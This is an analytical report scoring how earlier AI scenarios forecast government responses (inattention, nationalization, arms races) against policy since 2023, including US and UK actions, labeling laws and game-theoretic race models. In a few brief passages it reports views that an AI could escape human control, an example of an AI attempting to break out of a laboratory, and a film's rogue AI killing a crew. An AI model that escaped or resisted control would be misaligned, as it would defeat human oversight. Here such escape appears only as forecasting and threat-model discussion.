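# How earlier AI scenarios expected governments to respond, compared with policy since 2023

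## Which scenarios are compared, and how their claims about governments are scored

An AI scenario is a dated or ordered story of how artificial intelligence, and the world's reaction to it, might develop, offered as plausible rather than certain. Philosophers, investors and forecasters have published such stories, and closely related arguments, since about 2013. They usually concern one of two thresholds. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Most of the writers were mainly interested in the technology, but their stories also had to include what governments would do, even if that was nothing. Since 2023 governments have held international summits, opened testing bodies, passed laws and, in the United States, reversed some recent decisions. What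 the scenarios expected of governments can now be compared with that record.

Two expectations recur in this literature. One is that officials will pay little attention to advanced AI until a crisis or a frightening demonstration forces them to. The other is that the state will recognize what is at stake and take control of the leading developers, in the extreme case by nationalization, which means taking ownership of a company or project. Some writers expected both, with a long period of inattention followed by a takeover.

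This report compares six works. Muehlhauser (2013) wrote *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* as head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small group that studied the risks of advanced AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a short passage on governments, which Carrigan (2023) quotes at length in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*. *AI Nationalism* (June 2018), by the British technology investor Ian Hogarth, is entirely about rivalry between states. Daniel Kokotajlo posted "What 2026 looks like" in August 2021, before he worked at OpenAI and more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Leopold Aschenbrenner, also a former OpenAI researcher, made his case about government in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). Kokotajlo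 and four co-authors wrote *AI 2027* (April 2025), the first major release of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit he had founded. Because Kokotajlo wrote or co-wrote two of the six works, agreement between those two counts for less than agreement between works by unconnected people.

| Date | Author | Kind of text | Claim about governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Muehlhauser | Blog posts that open a research question | Elites will probably not handle the arrival of human-level AI well |
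| 2014 | Bostrom | Philosophical book | Once leading scientists think superintelligence is near, agencies will probably monitor projects, and states could nationalize a promising one |
| June 2018 | Hogarth | Essay based on a talk | AI pushes states into an arms race and protection of national champions |
| August 2021 | Kokotajlo | Year-by-year story, 2022 to 2026 | By 2026, patchy and poorly enforced rules against AI propaganda, with Western governments deadlocked |
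| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | Chapter in an essay series | Some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 |
| April 2025 | AI Futures Project | Dated scenario with two endings | Washington draws the leading company close without fully nationalizing it; China starts to nationalize AI research in mid-2026 |

### What kind of claim each writer made

The last column of the table hides some large differences. Aschenbrenner's claim is an unconditional forecast. He called it "not normative, but descriptive" and put dates on it. The AI Futures Project made another in *About Us*, a page that describes its war games. It predicted that major government intervention was unlikely before someone builds an automated research engineer, meaning an AI that can do the engineering work of an AI laboratory. Unconditional forecasts are the easiest to score because events can prove them wrong. Hogarth,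 for example, predicted that antitrust action against Google and Amazon would not happen in the United States, because Washington would care more about its position against China. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, and the Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in September 2023.

Each of Bostrom's claims has its own condition. In the passage that Carrigan quotes, intelligence agencies "would probably" begin to monitor AI researchers if prestigious scientists came to see a substantial chance of imminent superintelligence. A project that showed enough progress "could" then face prompt nationalization. If political elites took the risk seriously, governments "might" regulate or outlaw civilian work. The leading American developers are still private companies, but that alone does not refute the nationalization claim. A critic would also have to show that the scientific consensus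 had formed, and even then, Bostrom said only that nationalization "could" follow.

Other passages look like predictions but aren't. Muehlhauser set out an "argument for hope" that elites would cope, credited its basic structure to a colleague, Carl Shulman, and said he did not endorse it. In a follow-up post, *Elites and AI* (2013), his own answer was "probably not", so scoring the hopeful argument as his forecast would attribute to him the opposite of his view.

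Recommendations also have to be separated from predictions. Hogarth did this himself. He expected nationalism, but called it a dangerous path and hoped that AI would eventually become a global public good. He also urged the British government to invest in its own AI companies and protect them, but whether Britain took that advice doesn't affect whether he correctly predicted what states would do. Aschenbrenner's predictions are harder to separate from his recommendations, because the same pages argue that America will need a government project and that it will get one. Only the claim that America will get one can be scored as a prediction.

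Scoring depends on publication date as well as wording, because a scenario can earn credit only for what happened after it appeared. When Aschenbrenner wrote, AGI had already been the subject of Senate hearings and summits of world leaders, and AI companies had made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. He mentioned the commitments and said the level of American engagement had impressed him. He used these events as evidence, so they don't count as correct predictions. In *AI 2027*, a scene dated February 2027 has a fictional company present its newest model to the US AI Safety Institute. The institute was already at work when the scenario was published, so its existence earns no credit either. By October 2026, about eighteen months of events could be used to test *AI 2027*. They all fall within the period, through the end of 2026, for which *AI 2027* describes its forecast as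 much better grounded than the rest.

For the four older works, this difficulty applies to anything governments did before each work was published, but not to the summits, laws and orders of 2023 and later. The earlier actions matter for Kokotajlo.

### Four parts and four verdicts

A claim about governments becomes scorable once it has been through a simple division into four parts:

1. The antecedent, which is the condition the prediction depends on, such as "once scientists believe superintelligence is near". A common one is a warning shot: a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that might move governments to act.
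2. The actor. "The government" may mean a president, a legislature, a regulator, an American state or the European Union, and these often pull against each other. In the United States a good part of the fight has been over preemption, where federal law or action overrides state law.
3. The instrument, meaning the thing the actor does.
4. The date, or at least the order in which things happen.

The policy instrument is the hardest part of a claim to score, because writers used one dramatic word where governments have many tools. Soft nationalization, which stops short of nationalization, is the growth of state control over privately owned AI companies through contracts, security rules, testing, equity stakes or legal compulsion. One means of compulsion is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law that lets the president give government orders priority and demand information from industry for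 national defence. Milder tools include the safety institute, a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks. Laws also differ in which models they cover. Some apply to frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on the subject, uses the term general-purpose AI model for a model that can do many kinds of task and that companies can build into many products. Several laws set their thresholds by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A prediction of "regulation" that doesn't specify the tool or the models covered is hard to get wrong, so it deserves little credit.

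Each claim gets one of four verdicts. It is borne out if its condition was met and the actor used roughly the predicted instrument at roughly the predicted time. It is partly borne out if only some parts match. It is contradicted if the condition was met, or the date passed, and the actor did something else or nothing. It is not yet testable if the condition has not been met or the date has not passed.

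This report scores the parts of each claim separately because a claim can be right in some parts and wrong in others. One example is Kokotajlo's prediction of American restrictions on chip exports to China. *AI 2027* lists it among his early successes. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, lists it among the errors, because Kokotajlo had put the restrictions in mid-2024 and they came in late 2022. Both assessments are right. Kokotajlo had the correct actor and instrument but was more than a year out on the date, so the claim is partly borne out. Predicting too late a date for a policy is a much smaller fault than predicting a policy that never comes.

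There is another reason to be lenient about dates. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Clara Collier that he had never been confident that every detail of the 2021 story would happen; he wrote it year by year, each time choosing the most plausible continuation he could. Alexander described *AI 2027* as something like an 80th-percentile fast scenario, and most of its authors expected the events it describes to happen later. If a claim is off by a year, this report therefore counts that against its timing but not against the rest of the claim.

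Some claims may never be testable. In his section on 2024, Kokotajlo described the Chinese Communist Party internally bringing forward its timetable for annexing Taiwan, pleased with what AI persuasion had done for it elsewhere. Outsiders cannot see such a decision, so they cannot tell whether he guessed right.

### A worked example: rules against AI propaganda

In "What 2026 looks like", AI propaganda grows more powerful every year, until online life has split along ideological lines. The claim in Kokotajlo's row of the table comes from the part on 2026, which describes how governments have responded. Various countries have rules, but the rules are a patchwork. One might cover advertisers but not political campaigns, or social networks but not newspapers. Enforcement is often poor, and Western governments are deadlocked.

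In this claim, the antecedent is the surge in propaganda. The actors are governments in general, with Western governments mentioned specifically. The instrument is a set of partial, weakly enforced rules, and the date is 2026.

China and the EU have both adopted rules on disclosing AI-made content. China's regulations on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, require labels on certain kinds of AI-made content. Further measures, in force since September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires those who deploy AI to disclose deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that a viewer could take for genuine. The original text set August 2026 as the starting date. The Act also requires disclosure of AI-written text published to inform the public, but it exempts text that has passed human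 review and for which a person or company holds editorial responsibility. A newspaper and an anonymous account could therefore have different disclosure duties for the same AI-written paragraph, which is close to the kind of gap Kokotajlo described.

The patchwork is even more obvious in the United States. By the end of 2025 Congress had passed no general law against AI-made political deception. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 covers intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-made ones. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing law on automated calls covers AI-generated voices, after calls imitating Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to skip the primary. More than twenty states have laws on election deepfakes, some requiring a label and others banning the material for a period before the vote. A federal judge struck down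 two of California's laws in August 2025.

The claim that enforcement would be poor is harder to judge. The commission fined the political consultant behind the Biden calls six million dollars, but a New Hampshire jury later acquitted him of the criminal charges. One case is too little evidence, and the European duties are too recent to have a track record. The predicted deadlock occurred in Congress on political speech, but not in the European Union, which passed a single act for all its member states. The patchwork prediction was therefore correct and on time, the prediction of poor enforcement is plausible but unsettled, and the deadlock prediction is half right.

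Kokotajlo did badly on the antecedent, the rise in AI-generated propaganda, which Alexander wrote "failed to materialize". Kokotajlo mostly agreed in his interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He said he had basically missed on this one, because some of it had happened but far less than he had feared. In 2021 many technology companies seemed to him to be on the left and to be using moderation to influence public debate. He had therefore expected them to use AI for the same purpose, and conservatives to respond by building their own internet. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and several companies became neutral or moved towards Donald Trump. Kokotajlo kept "huge error bars" because the people who run bot farms do not publish their results. He thought the effect might be negligible, or as large as he had predicted but hard to see. His concession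 covers only the harm, since he and Collier did not discuss the passage on regulation.

The rules came in about the form he described, but without the flood of propaganda he expected would provoke them. Legislators seem to have acted on a handful of incidents and on fear of what might follow. The claim is therefore partly borne out, since he was largely right about the response but not about its cause.

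The part Kokotajlo got right was not very hard to predict. California and Texas had both passed laws on election deepfakes in 2019, and China had ordered labels on synthetic audio and video the same year. Because this patchwork had begun before he wrote, the rule that denies Aschenbrenner credit for the summits of 2023 also lowers Kokotajlo's score somewhat. One would also expect new rules in almost any field to cover some cases, miss others and be weakly enforced at first.

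*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), by an outside grader, scores 35 claims from the story's sections on 2022, 2023 and 2024. The grader marked 19 as totally correct, 9 as ambiguous or partially correct, and 7 as totally incorrect. The printed totals for the last two categories are 8 and 6, but these are addition errors, since the yearly rows add up to 9 and 7. Accuracy fell as the story moved further from its date of writing. Of the nine claims about 2022, the grader marked seven as totally correct, one as ambiguous and one as wrong. Of the ten about 2023, five were totally correct, four ambiguous and one wrong. Of the sixteen about 2024, seven were totally correct, four ambiguous and five wrong.

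The original count of 35 claims was correct, although a commenter on the post who spotted the mistake concluded that it should rise to 37. The reported average score also doesn't match the yearly counts, which the commenter did not raise. The grader gave each claim 0, 1 or 2 points for correctness and reported an average of 1.43, but the yearly counts give an average of about 1.34.

Slightly more than half is an impressive score for a story its author never meant as a list of firm predictions, but the score is rough. The grader spent about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several marks after showing them to Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on *AI 2027*. Lifland had not reviewed every claim carefully. A separate difficulty scale ran from 1, for what was already generally known, to 5, for a prediction with no trend behind it. The patchwork of propaganda rules would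 probably fall near the middle, as speculative but on trend.

The regulation passage was never graded, however, because Kokotajlo placed it in 2026 and the grading stops at 2024. The 19 correct claims are therefore not evidence for or against it. The grader had the impression that the specific technical claims had done better than those about broader effects on society. The essay's section on 2024 also mentions in passing what political campaigns were doing before "Harris' election", as if her win were a given. Trump won that election, and the result shaped much of American AI policy.

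## What was expected to draw governments' attention, and what did

Governments made rules on AI propaganda without the flood of propaganda that Kokotajlo expected to provoke them. What prompts governments to act also matters for advanced AI as a whole, because officials have to notice a technology before the state can regulate it or take it over. Between 2013 and 2024, several writers gave very different accounts of what would make officials notice.

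### What the writers expected

Muehlhauser set out an "argument for hope" without endorsing it. The argument is that visible signals will probably come before human-level AI, that the world's elites (its leading decision-makers) will probably take safety measures if they see those signals, and that elites who take such measures will manage the transition well.

Each step had some support. Performance in vision, speech and games was mostly improving smoothly, and tests comparing machines with people were expected to shape public opinion. Governments had already acted on the risk from asteroids and spent heavily on climate change, and even selfish leaders would have reason to reduce a risk to themselves. Leaders could also use rough guides such as Nobel prizes to find the best expert opinion.

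Muehlhauser was not very reassured. He wrote that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, and he gave climate change as one example, although the hopeful argument counts spending on climate change as a success. He put the chance that no visible signals would come at more than 10%, and he expected whatever safety measures elites took to be insufficient. Attention alone would not have been enough for him, because elites can notice a warning and still ignore it or respond weakly.

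*Elites and AI* collected opinions that, it cautioned, did not represent any particular group. Wei Dai, a cryptographer, thought that some AI would probably cross a threshold of intelligence and escape control, even if AI capability and AI control both seemed to advance steadily. He thought mainstream elites might then make a "last-minute scramble" to slow AI down and learn to control it, most likely too late to make a difference.

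Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected concern to build much earlier. He thought it would become fairly clear, perhaps years ahead, that AI able to compete broadly with human workers was coming, and that governments would grow more concerned as this became obvious. He also expected people to deal with slightly easier problems of controlling AI before they faced each harder one. In April 2024 he joined the US government's response as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute.

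The economist James Miller worried about what governments would do after they noticed AI. The first country to build obedient superhuman AI could shut down its rivals' projects, so rival nations might race to build it even though they saw the danger and wanted an agreement to go slowly. If Miller was right, more government attention could make the situation more dangerous.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no moment of clarity would come. He began with an experiment, published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which groups of three students answered a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of the eight groups, nobody reported it. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors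 who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back mainly because they fear looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish.

He made three predictions on this basis:

- No sign short of a working AGI will bring general agreement that AGI is near, because the smoke "is always going to be arguable".
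- If the public does panic, it will do so for bad reasons, "set off by a Hollywood movie", and over relatively trivial dangers.
- Institutions that are now failing badly will not become competent after the next shock. He called this the law of continued failure.

None of these predictions implies that officials will ignore AI. Officials could hold many hearings and still disagree about how close AGI is. Yudkowsky's fire alarm is also different from a warning shot. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an AI safety reference page, gives an AI's attempt to break out of a laboratory as a typical warning shot. A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be a fire alarm only if people widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would follow soon after. When AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, no such agreement existed, and none formed afterward.

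Aschenbrenner expected a consensus on AI to form quickly, and his model was the US response to Covid in February and March 2020. In *Situational Awareness* he recalled that almost nobody around him took Covid seriously in those weeks, and that the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within a few weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP, a response he called "late, crude, blunt". He expected scientists, executives and officials to agree gradually that superintelligence was close, helped by frightening demonstrations. By about 2026 or 2027, he thought, the mood in Washington would turn sombre and a government project would follow.

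The main disagreement between Yudkowsky and Aschenbrenner is whether people can agree that AGI is near before anyone has built it. Aschenbrenner's Covid precedent is weaker than it seems, because by mid-March 2020 officials could count cases and deaths and see what was happening in Italian hospitals. Nobody has a comparable count for the distance to AGI. His other precedent, the atomic bomb, is closer, because the physicists also had to convince officials about a technology nobody had yet built. He recounts that the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000, and that for months an American committee ignored a British conclusion that a bomb was inevitable. But the physicists had to win over only a small number of officials in wartime, not the public or a profession that was arguing in the open.

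| Account | What officials notice | What would confirm it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for hope | Visible progress in AI | Safety measures follow the progress and prove adequate | Clear signals, then no measures or measures that fail |
| Dai | Danger at the last minute | Officials try to slow AI only shortly before people lose control of it | Serious efforts to slow or control AI long before |
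| Christiano | AGI in plain view, perhaps years off | Concern inside governments grows for years before AGI, as its approach becomes clear | Governments do little until AGI arrives |
| Yudkowsky | Signs that people dispute | Experts still disagree about the nearness of AGI after each milestone | A milestone after which nearly everyone agrees |
| Aschenbrenner | A consensus, helped by frightening demonstrations | A sudden and very large state response by 2028 | Only gradual or partial measures by then |

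### From ChatGPT to the voluntary commitments

American officials had paid some attention to AI before ChatGPT. The Obama White House published a report on it in October 2016, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing that November. In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued its blueprint for an "AI Bill of Rights". *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities* (Ambrose, 2023) mentions the blueprint as background to President Biden's later meetings. The blueprint covered matters such as discrimination and privacy but hardly addressed the prospect of AGI.

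OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In an interview with Steven Levy of WIRED (2024), Arati Prabhakar, President Joe Biden's science adviser, gave the best account of how Biden was introduced to it. In March 2023 she took a laptop into the Oval Office. Biden had just given Bruce Springsteen a medal and joked about a lawsuit between New Jersey and Delaware, so her team asked ChatGPT to explain the case to a first grader. They also had it write a Supreme Court brief, and a song about the case in Springsteen's style. They used an image generator to make a picture of Biden's dog behind the presidential desk. Biden said he couldn't believe it could do that. When Levy asked which issues had engaged Biden most after the demonstration, Prabhakar said the main change was in "his sense of urgency".

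She was describing her own success a year later, so her account should be checked against another. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, supported it in October 2023, when he said in an interview carried by News 12 that Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Reed also mentioned the fake pictures of the president and his dog, and added voice cloning, which requires only three seconds of a person's speech. Both advisers remembered Biden reacting to things he saw and heard himself.

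The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter on 22 March, the same month as the demonstration. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk and thousands of others. No leading laboratory announced a pause in response, and no government imposed one. The letter got wide press coverage and probably helped make extreme risks a respectable subject, but Prabhakar didn't mention it when she explained Biden's change of mood.

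On 4 April 2023, Biden discussed AI with his council of science advisers. When a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, he replied, "It remains to be seen. It could be." He said companies should make sure their products are safe before releasing them, and he pointed to what social media had done to young people's mental health (*Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*, 2023).

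Social media came up again on 16 May, when a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, the psychologist Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM. The transcript is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording in which software trained on his speeches imitated his voice, reading words written by ChatGPT. He asked what would have happened if it had endorsed Ukraine's surrender. He said Congress had missed its chance to act on social media and now had an obligation to act on AI before the threats became real.

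Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, said that "a year ago, we couldn't have had this hearing", because the technology had not yet come to wide public attention. The 2016 hearing shows that he exaggerated, but he was right that this one had an audience because the public had noticed AI. Roll Call's *Senators use hearings to explore regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023) also linked lawmakers' interest to AI's new prominence. Hawley wondered whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Blumenthal called the loss of millions of jobs "perhaps the biggest nightmare".

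### Britain's change of course

Britain changed direction more sharply than the United States. In March 2023 its government said it would divide responsibility for AI among existing bodies, Rappler reported. The government called this approach "agile" and proposed no new AI law. On 12 June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak told a technology conference in London that leading on AI also meant leading on AI safety, because the technology's pioneers were themselves warning of extreme risks.

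In between, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak received Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street in May. After a polite discussion of economic opportunities, he surprised them by turning to the risks. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME that he wanted to know why the three had signed a worrying declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to the summit he was planning for November and got each of them to agree to let British officials test their newest models before release.

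The declaration must be the one-sentence statement on extinction organized by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, as ITPro Today recounts, including all three of Sunak's visitors. But the Center published the statement on 30 May, and the government's notice, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), dates the meeting to 24 May. Either Sunak had learned of the statement while the organizers were still collecting signatures, or TIME's informants confused two events. The joint communiqué of 24 May, quoted in a forum post titled *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, already listed "existential threats" among the subjects discussed, so the statement's public release cannot explain the meeting.

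The government had also set up a task force a month before the meeting, modeled on its Covid vaccine unit. Covid did shape the British response to AI, but not in the way Aschenbrenner later imagined. Officials copied the unit's structure, a small expert team with money and direct access to the prime minister, and they had no emergency to deal with at the time.

Expert warnings seem to have influenced Sunak more than Biden. They were so persuasive because the people who ran the companies had joined in. Chief executives have a commercial reason to call their products safe, so their signatures under a statement about extinction are more surprising than professors' signatures. Sceptics replied at the time that such warnings also advertise how powerful the products are, and that large companies can benefit from rules that burden smaller rivals. Sunak asked about the signatures, evidently because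 he thought they needed explaining.

### The promises of July

Biden's advisers met with company heads throughout the spring and early summer of 2023. Biden described these meetings on 20 June in *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). At one of them, in May, he and Vice President Kamala Harris had stressed to the chief executives that they were responsible for making their products safe. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The seven companies promised to have people inside and outside the company test their systems before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and to develop ways to mark AI-made content. The commitments themselves carried no penalties.

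Four days later the Judiciary Committee held its fifth hearing on AI that year, according to *The Future is Here* (2023), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The witnesses were Amodei, Bengio and Russell, all well placed to discuss catastrophic risk. The summary from Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, began with his questions about threats to elections.

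Fortune (2023) reported that Biden watched the latest "Mission: Impossible" film at Camp David that summer. In it, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills the crew. This recalls Yudkowsky's line about a Hollywood movie, but the film reached cinemas in July, after the laptop demonstration and the meetings with the science advisers and the chief executives, so it can't have prompted them. Reed said only that it gave an already concerned president more to worry about. By the time Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of October, his cabinet had discussed the subject at two meetings.

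### Did governments sleep until a crisis?

The simple expectation that governments would not pay attention to AI was wrong. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, the American president, the British prime minister and a Senate committee had all taken up AI, and the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had called for "guardrails" at their May meeting in Hiroshima, as Verdict noted. There had been frauds and fake images, but no disaster. A product that officials could try for themselves drew their attention first, followed by warnings from the people who built such products.

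Calling ChatGPT a crisis would make it impossible to disprove the claim that governments wait for one. ChatGPT did shock people, but if a popular and mostly harmless product counts as a crisis, so does any event that draws attention.

A better defence is that the scenarios were about superintelligence, and officials noticed other risks. Blumenthal talked mostly about jobs, fraud and elections, and Biden's advisers remembered fake images and cloned voices. This defence works fairly well for Washington but badly for London, where Sunak asked about extinction before he asked for anything else on safety. Even in Washington, the most extreme risks were on the agenda by the summer, though seldom at the top.

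Christiano was most accurate about timing. Governments became concerned, and people inside them began to work on the problem, well before there was general agreement that someone had built AGI. He was less accurate about the cause. He expected concern to rise as the approach of AGI became obvious, but experts publicly disagreed about whether it was approaching throughout 2023, and officials became concerned without settling that question.

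The first two steps of the argument for hope have held, at least in a weak sense, since visible signals came and some safety measures followed. But the signal that mattered was different from those the argument described. The argument relied on benchmarks and smooth curves, which had been rising for a decade without much effect on politicians. Nobel prizes came up briefly, when a prizewinning physicist told Biden how AI could help explain the origins of the universe, but that was an opportunity rather than a danger. It is not yet possible to test whether the measures are adequate, which is the step Muehlhauser doubted most.

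Yudkowsky's main prediction has held so far, because no milestone has produced agreement about how near AGI is. In his account, a fire alarm leads people to share a belief and stops them being embarrassed to act on it. ChatGPT did little for the shared belief, but it removed much of the embarrassment, so he was too pessimistic on that point. Aschenbrenner recalled that people had hesitated to be associated with AGI until 2023. Yudkowsky had also assumed that convincing conversation would come very late. In his sketch of the last years before AGI, sceptics still point out that no AI can hold a sensible conversation. ChatGPT came close enough to doing so to surprise a president, but nobody in government took it for AGI.

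He was wrong about what would trigger panic, and there was little real panic. Events alone cannot settle whether the dangers that officials chose were "relatively trivial", because that depends on how likely one thinks the catastrophic ones are.

The two accounts of a late rush are harder to judge. The last-minute scramble Dai described can't be tested yet, because the last minute can only be identified afterwards. Events in 2023 don't support it, though, since officials made almost no attempt to slow AI down. The events of 2023 also fit poorly with Aschenbrenner's analogy. In March 2020 governments went from doing very little to taking extreme measures within weeks, whereas in 2023 they held meetings for months and obtained promises. His predicted dates run to 2028, and the alarming incidents of 2026 are more relevant to them than anything in 2023.

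### Attention and action

One could object that officials noticed and talked but let the companies carry on. Muehlhauser had said beforehand that elites often fail despite plenty of warning, and Congress is the best evidence for his view. In September 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that "there will be regulation" and that only its timing and content were undecided, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. He and Hawley had published a framework for a law the week before. By the end of 2025, Congress had not enacted it or any other general law on the safety of frontier models.

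Dick Durbin, the chairman of the full committee, had partly explained this in May, when he said that the founders created the Senate to slow things down, not to deal with rapid change. The week before, he added, the committee had unanimously approved four bills on the online abuse of children, a problem that had waited almost two decades for attention. Those bills still had to pass both chambers. Since legislation moved that slowly even on a problem that united the committee, there was little reason to expect a year of interest in chatbots to produce a law.

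The reply is correct about Congress, but it doesn't support the claim that governments would fail to pay attention. A writer who predicted inattention and then, when officials paid attention, complains that they did too little has switched predictions. The two problems also call for different remedies, because a warning can alert an inattentive official but doesn't help one who already agrees and lacks the votes.

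Governments' attention did have effects. Sunak got a promise of early access to the leading models and had a task force to use it, although TIME found that officials were still working out what "early or priority access" meant after he had announced it. Biden got public commitments on testing, then issued an order on his own authority. Both leaders could act quickly because they didn't need a vote in the legislature and the companies were willing to agree. But the resulting measures were weak, because the companies could interpret their promises loosely and a successor could drop measures the legislature had never passed.

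Judgments of this response depend on the standard used. Yudkowsky thought that a competent civilization would have started work long before any sign appeared, and by that standard every government fails. By the usual pace of technology policy, producing a testing body and a set of public commitments within a year of a product's release is fast. The evidence from 2023 isn't enough to settle which standard is right, because the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is and how much time remains.

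## Summits and safety institutes

A government that worries about AI must still deal with rivals that don't, or that want to use it as a weapon. Writers who considered how governments would respond to AI therefore had to decide whether governments would cooperate. In *Singularity Rising* (2012), James Miller gave the most precise reason to expect that they wouldn't.

### The race as a prisoner's dilemma

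In a passage that *Elites and AI* quotes at length, Miller imagined that the American and Chinese militaries both want superhuman AI, and that each can build it slowly or quickly. Going slowly makes it less likely that the AI will destroy humanity, so the two countries might agree to do that. But if the United States knows that China will keep the agreement, it may prefer to go quickly, accepting some extra risk of disaster for a much better chance of being first. If it expects China to break the agreement, it may also prefer to go quickly, to avoid losing. China can reason the same way.

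Miller gave no figures, but invented ones make the structure easier to see. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a country, losing it to the rival is worth 20, and a catastrophe is worth 0. If both go at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one goes quickly, it wins 80% of the time. The chance of catastrophe is 5% when both go slowly, 15% when one goes quickly and 25% when both do. The expected payoffs are then:

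| | China goes slowly | China goes quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **US goes slowly** | 57 each | US 31, China 71 |
| **US goes quickly** | US 71, China 31 | 45 each |

If China goes slowly, the United States gets 71 by rushing and 57 by holding back. If China rushes, the United States gets 45 by rushing and 31 by holding back. Rushing is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice, so each country ends up with 45 when both could have had 57 by holding back. A game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever each player does best by rushing alone, second best if both hold back, third best if both rush, and worst by holding back alone.

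However, the order depends on the numbers. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 40% when one country rushes and 60% when both do. Rushing alone is then worth 50, less than the 57 from joint restraint, so each country would rush only if it expected the other to. Reassurance, which changes nothing in Miller's version, could be enough to stop the race. If instead the dangers are as they were at first, but losing is worth 80 because the winner would share the benefits, holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does.

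Miller's argument therefore depends on two judgements, about how much danger haste adds and how bad it would be to lose. The economist Robin Hanson called Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely, but did not explain why. Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did give a reason when replying to another pessimist quoted in *Elites and AI*. She argued that somebody would have profited if Germany had built the atomic bomb first, but that nobody profits from an AI that escapes control and kills everyone, so countries have a strong incentive to solve the problem together. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also accepts the dilemma as a model of nuclear arms races but rejects it for AI, and credits the researcher Katja Grace with having made the point before.

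Some researchers still describe the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, including Abraham, Kavner and Moon of RAND, an American research organization, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a single round of the game between the United States and China. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth in the model, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other.

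Countries that expect to face the same choice again can sometimes escape the dilemma, because each can respond to cheating by rushing in every later round. With the payoffs in the table, this threat deters cheating if each country values the next round at a little more than half of the present one. Miller's assumptions rule this out, because the winner can immediately shut down its rivals' projects, leaving no later round in which the loser could retaliate.

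### Treaties, inspectors and joint projects

Writers who hoped for cooperation usually borrowed their models from the atomic age. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activity and inspect the rest. No country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to disarm first and refused to give up its own veto, and the plan failed.

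Several later proposals for AI borrowed parts of this design. Some authors wanted a treaty with verifiable limits on computing power, while others wanted a single international project to build superintelligence, or a worldwide ban on building it. In May 2023 three of OpenAI's leaders suggested an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency. These were recommendations, so they can't be judged as forecasts. Aschenbrenner, however, forecast a close pact among democracies, modelled on the secret wartime agreement between Britain and the United States to build the atomic bomb. In *AI 2027*, Washington and Beijing make a deal late in the story, and their AI systems do much of the negotiating.

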